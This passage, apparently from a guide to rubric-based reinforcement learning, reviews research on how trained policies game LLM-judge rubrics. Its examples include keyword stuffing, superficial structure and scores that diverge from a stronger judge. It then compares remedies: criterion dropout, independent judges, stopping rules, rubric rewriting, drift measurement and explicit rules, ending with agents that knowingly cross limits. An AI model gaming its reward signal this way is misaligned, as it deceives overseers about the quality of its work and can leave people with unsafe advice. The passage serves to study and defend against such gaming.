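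| Revised after a model wrote passing answers with confirmed defects | 77.09% |

Writing out the bad answers helped much more than asking a model to criticise its own rubric, which helped only slightly. An approver should therefore write such answers out in full instead of asking colleagues whether they can see a problem. Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, since the average on one group of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. However, if the model that confirms defects is wrong, the revised rubric will contain its mistake.

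The approver should also include a harmless paraphrase, as ProRubric's edited-answer test did, to see how much noise to expect.

### Hold back some criteria

A policy can learn a habit that satisfies the same criterion on thousands of questions. For example, opening every answer with a bulleted summary will usually earn credit for "well organised", whatever the bullets contain. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such habits earn credit less reliably by changing which criteria count.

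The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria per question and the science rubrics about 27. At each training step, a program dropped a new random selection of 30 or 50 per cent of each question's criteria, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a question were scored on the same criteria so that their rewards were comparable. Tests always used the full rubric.

To track hidden quality, the researchers had the policy answer separate test questions, each with its own rubric, every 20 training steps. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored these answers, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs at least 20 times as much per word. With the full rubric in medicine, the score Claude gave the largest policy peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent.

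Claude's scores for this 8-billion-parameter policy were as follows:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped mainly by slowing the decline, and a lot of gaming remained. In science, the score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, even with the best version, the training judge credited 37.2 per cent of criteria that Claude rejected, down from 40.4 per cent. Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria made the late score slightly worse than dropping none. Smaller policies also mostly benefited, but the best rate varied, and nearly every setting had only one run.

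Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states a requirement twice and each copy has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, at least one copy remains three times out of four. Dropping similar criteria together raised Claude's late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The mathematics explains why dropout might work, and also why it could be a problem for the gas company. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ the amount by which an answer beats its group's average on that criterion. The answer's total lead is $u=\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If a program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

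$$
\text{average lead}=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2
$$

Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten. With $f=0.5$, both have an average lead of 5, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first answer and only 1.6 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for an answer whose lead comes from one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it causes the improvement.

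But an answer can also score higher because of one criterion that really matters. Telling the customer to leave the house may be the only difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one, and dropout makes that signal noisier too. The company could exempt that criterion from dropout so that it always counts. Yang and colleagues mention such exemptions as an extension they haven't tried.

### Another judge and a date to stop

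A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the training judge, so it should preferably come from another company. It should also compare answers without seeing the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that quality declined even with a strong training judge, and a second judge that only applied the same rubric would have missed the decline.

The approver should get the stopping rule in writing before training, because a rising score makes it tempting to continue. For instance, the company could check the independent score every 20 steps, stop when it has stayed below its best for three checks in a row, and keep the version that scored best. If the medical score had fallen steadily after step 240, this rule would have ended the run at about step 300.

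The dropout results suggest that a good stopping rule may matter more than dropout. If a developer kept the best version of each 8-billion-parameter policy, dropout would add at most 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science, whereas scores late in training differ by about 2 and 7 points with and without dropout. Dropout is still worth considering when a developer can't check the policy often, since it adds no calls to a judge.

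Choosing the best of 30 checks slightly overstates how good the winner is, so the company should test it again on new questions. If a second judge is too expensive, the self-internalization gap can also indicate when to stop, although it misses whatever the rubric omits. Stopping early limits optimisation more crudely than a quantilizer does and offers no guarantee about rare disasters.

### Rubrics rewritten during training

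Policies find loopholes that nobody predicted, so several teams now revise the rubric as training proceeds. Fan and Yoon alternate between training the policy and adjusting the goal. While the policy trains, the rubric stays fixed, and the judge gives each criterion three scores:

- whether the answer fulfils the requirement
- whether the required content is there at all
- whether the answer and the permitted evidence support it

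The criterion's score is the smallest of the three scores, again following Bellman and Zadeh's rule. An answer that lacks the content should therefore score zero, even if the judge rates it highly.

Between rounds of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model also proposes clearer wording, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a proposal only if the judge's verdicts on 20 held-out cases move closer to a reference panel's by more than 0.02 and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. Both the panel and the reviewer work from the original rubric. This is sensible because comparing each proposal with the latest version would let small changes in meaning add up.

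Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, the method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three models. Much of this gain may have little to do with rewriting, because the best of three other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of the full method on the same test. Each result also comes from a single run. Switching off the rewriting is a better test of its effect. When Fan and Yoon did this by freezing both the wording and the weights, accuracy on a difficult set of health conversations fell by 3.17 points.

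In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search the web and write research reports, changing the rubric at every step. Each question had some permanent criteria, and a language model added others after comparing the trained model's latest answers. Some of these penalised faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. The system discarded an added criterion if every answer got the same score on it, and kept those whose scores varied most between answers. This training raised the model's average score on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6.

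Once every answer tells the customer to leave the house, that selection rule would drop the criterion because it no longer separates the answers. This does no harm while every answer passes, but if the policy later stops giving this advice, nothing penalises it, so a safety requirement should be permanent. The dropout experiments are another reason for caution. When Yang and colleagues gave extra weight to the criteria that separated answers most, Claude's late medical score fell to 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. Their criteria were fixed, though, and a changing set might not have this problem.

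Reading the final rubric isn't enough to audit a goal that changes during training. Fan and Yoon trained a fresh copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on the final wording alone, and its accuracy on the health conversations rose from 8.83 to 9.04. The full method had reached 13.02, and ordinary training on a fixed rubric 10.56. The final rubric therefore doesn't account for most of what the policy learned.

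The auditor needs the whole history, which is long. Fan and Yoon's system revised 4,727 of its 10,448 health criteria at least once. At an average of 46 words each, one version of the revised criteria alone is over 200,000 words. A person could read every change to an essential criterion and a random sample of the rest, provided the developers keep each version with its date and the answer that prompted the change. The automatic checks don't replace this reading, because in the published set-up for health questions the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, judges the answers, proposes the revisions, reviews them and serves as the reference panel. A misreading that it makes consistently could therefore pass every check.

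A goal that changes over time can therefore be audited in principle, but only against fixed references. The gas company would need its original statement of intent, a fixed set of human-scored answers, and an outside judge that the rewriting system never uses.

### Review the wording afterwards

Even if nobody edits the rubric, its words may come to mean something else in practice. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift, and propose measuring it by scoring a fixed set of answers at the start of training and again at step $t$:

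$$
\text{Drift}(t)=1-\text{correlation between the scores at step } t \text{ and the original scores}
$$

Like the interpretability indices for tuned curves, this correlation compares the present meaning with an earlier one. Shan and Shao say that nobody has validated it yet, and it misses two problems. If the judge becomes more lenient by the same amount on every answer, the correlation stays at 1. If the judge never changes, its scores for the old answers hardly change either, even when the policy has found a new way to exploit it.

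The review therefore also needs fresh answers. Staff could take 50 that the judge gave full marks for the referral and check whether each would tell a frightened customer what to do. If many fail, the company should revise the criterion before training again. It should also add the failures to its fixed set so that it can test the next wording on them.

### Turning the words into rules

Another remedy is to turn the goal into explicit rules instead of relying on a judge's reading of it. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, argue that people need help writing precise specifications because they state goals vaguely and AI systems follow them literally. Engineers can check explicit rules for contradictions and trace each rule to the goal it serves.

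In their system, GPT-4o mini receives a driving goal and legal and safety principles, some from a formal version of German traffic rules and others from ChatGPT. The model lists conditions for achieving the goal, merges those that overlap, and judges which are necessary and which combinations are sufficient. It also translates the conditions into logic. A separate stage is meant to reject rules that contradict one another or break safety requirements, but the published results cover only the writing of rules for two scenarios.

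One scenario is merging into heavy traffic. The model reduced eight conditions to four, including that the driver stays in control. It translated "driver maintains control of the vehicle" as

$$
\forall x\,\bigl(\neg\text{collide}(x)\leftarrow \text{safe gap in front}(x)\wedge\text{safe gap behind}(x)\wedge\neg\text{lane change}(x)\bigr)
$$

In words, the rule is that a vehicle doesn't collide if it has safe gaps in front and behind and isn't changing lanes. But merging usually means changing lanes, so the rule usually doesn't apply to the manoeuvre it was written for. The rule for "sufficient distance to merge safely" has the same fault, because under it the gaps are safe when traffic is *not* dense, which leaves out dense traffic. Both rules could pass a check for contradictions, because they can't contradict anything in situations where they don't apply.

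The second scenario is keeping a constant speed on a motorway. The model listed two sets of conditions as sufficient, and one of them omits "no obstacles". A car using this set could hold its speed towards a stationary lorry. Rehan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the prompt and that their principles may not cover every situation.

Rules for written answers also have loopholes. One medical rubric in the dropout experiments concerns nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. It requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A program could check for both, and a policy could include both without helping a parent.

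The gas company could likewise require the first sentence to contain "leave the house" and the emergency number. "You would only need to leave the house and phone this number if the smell were strong" would then pass, while "Get outside now" would fail. The vague wording would have accepted "Get outside now", but it also let the judge accept a remark about referrals in general.

Anyone can find a loophole in a precise rule by reading the rule. The loophole works the same way every time, and the company can close it with another clause. A loophole in a vague standard depends on how a particular judge reads the standard, so it may appear or vanish when the company changes judges. But a standard can handle cases that nobody foresaw. If a customer writes that she is deaf, the revised criterion penalises an answer that tells her to leave and text for help, because the criterion demands a phone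 call. A sensible judge applying "clearly" would not penalise that answer. Every extra clause also makes a set of rules harder to maintain, which Rehan and colleagues name as an old weakness of rule-based systems.

Most companies will want some of each. Yu and colleagues use program checks wherever possible, to give the policy less to exploit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system called StitchCUDA that pairs a rubric with a reward for working code, so code that only looks good earns nothing overall. For the gas company, a program could check the emergency number and a judge could apply the revised criterion. A second, deliberately broad criterion could ask whether a frightened person would understand the instructions on first reading. The revised criterion no longer covers that part of "clearly", so without the second one, "Egress should precede telephonic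 notification" would have a good chance of full marks.

### What each repair leaves

| Repair | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several readers | Words that people understand differently | Anything all the readers overlook |
| Edited answers | Credit for missing or superficial content | Tricks that nobody thought to write |
| Dropping criteria | Habits that exploit one criterion | Requirements missing from the whole rubric |
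| An independent judge | The training judge's own mistakes | Blind spots that both judges share |
| A stopping rule | Decline late in training | Faults learned before the peak |
| Rewriting during training | Loopholes that appear as the policy changes | Mistakes by the model that rewrites, and a long history to audit |
| Explicit rules | Differences in interpretation | Unforeseen cases and answers that only match keywords |

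None of these repairs deals with an agent that understands a limit and crosses it anyway. The approver can confirm that "stay within the assigned server" is clear to every reader and judge, but needs a record of the agent's actions to tell whether it stayed there.
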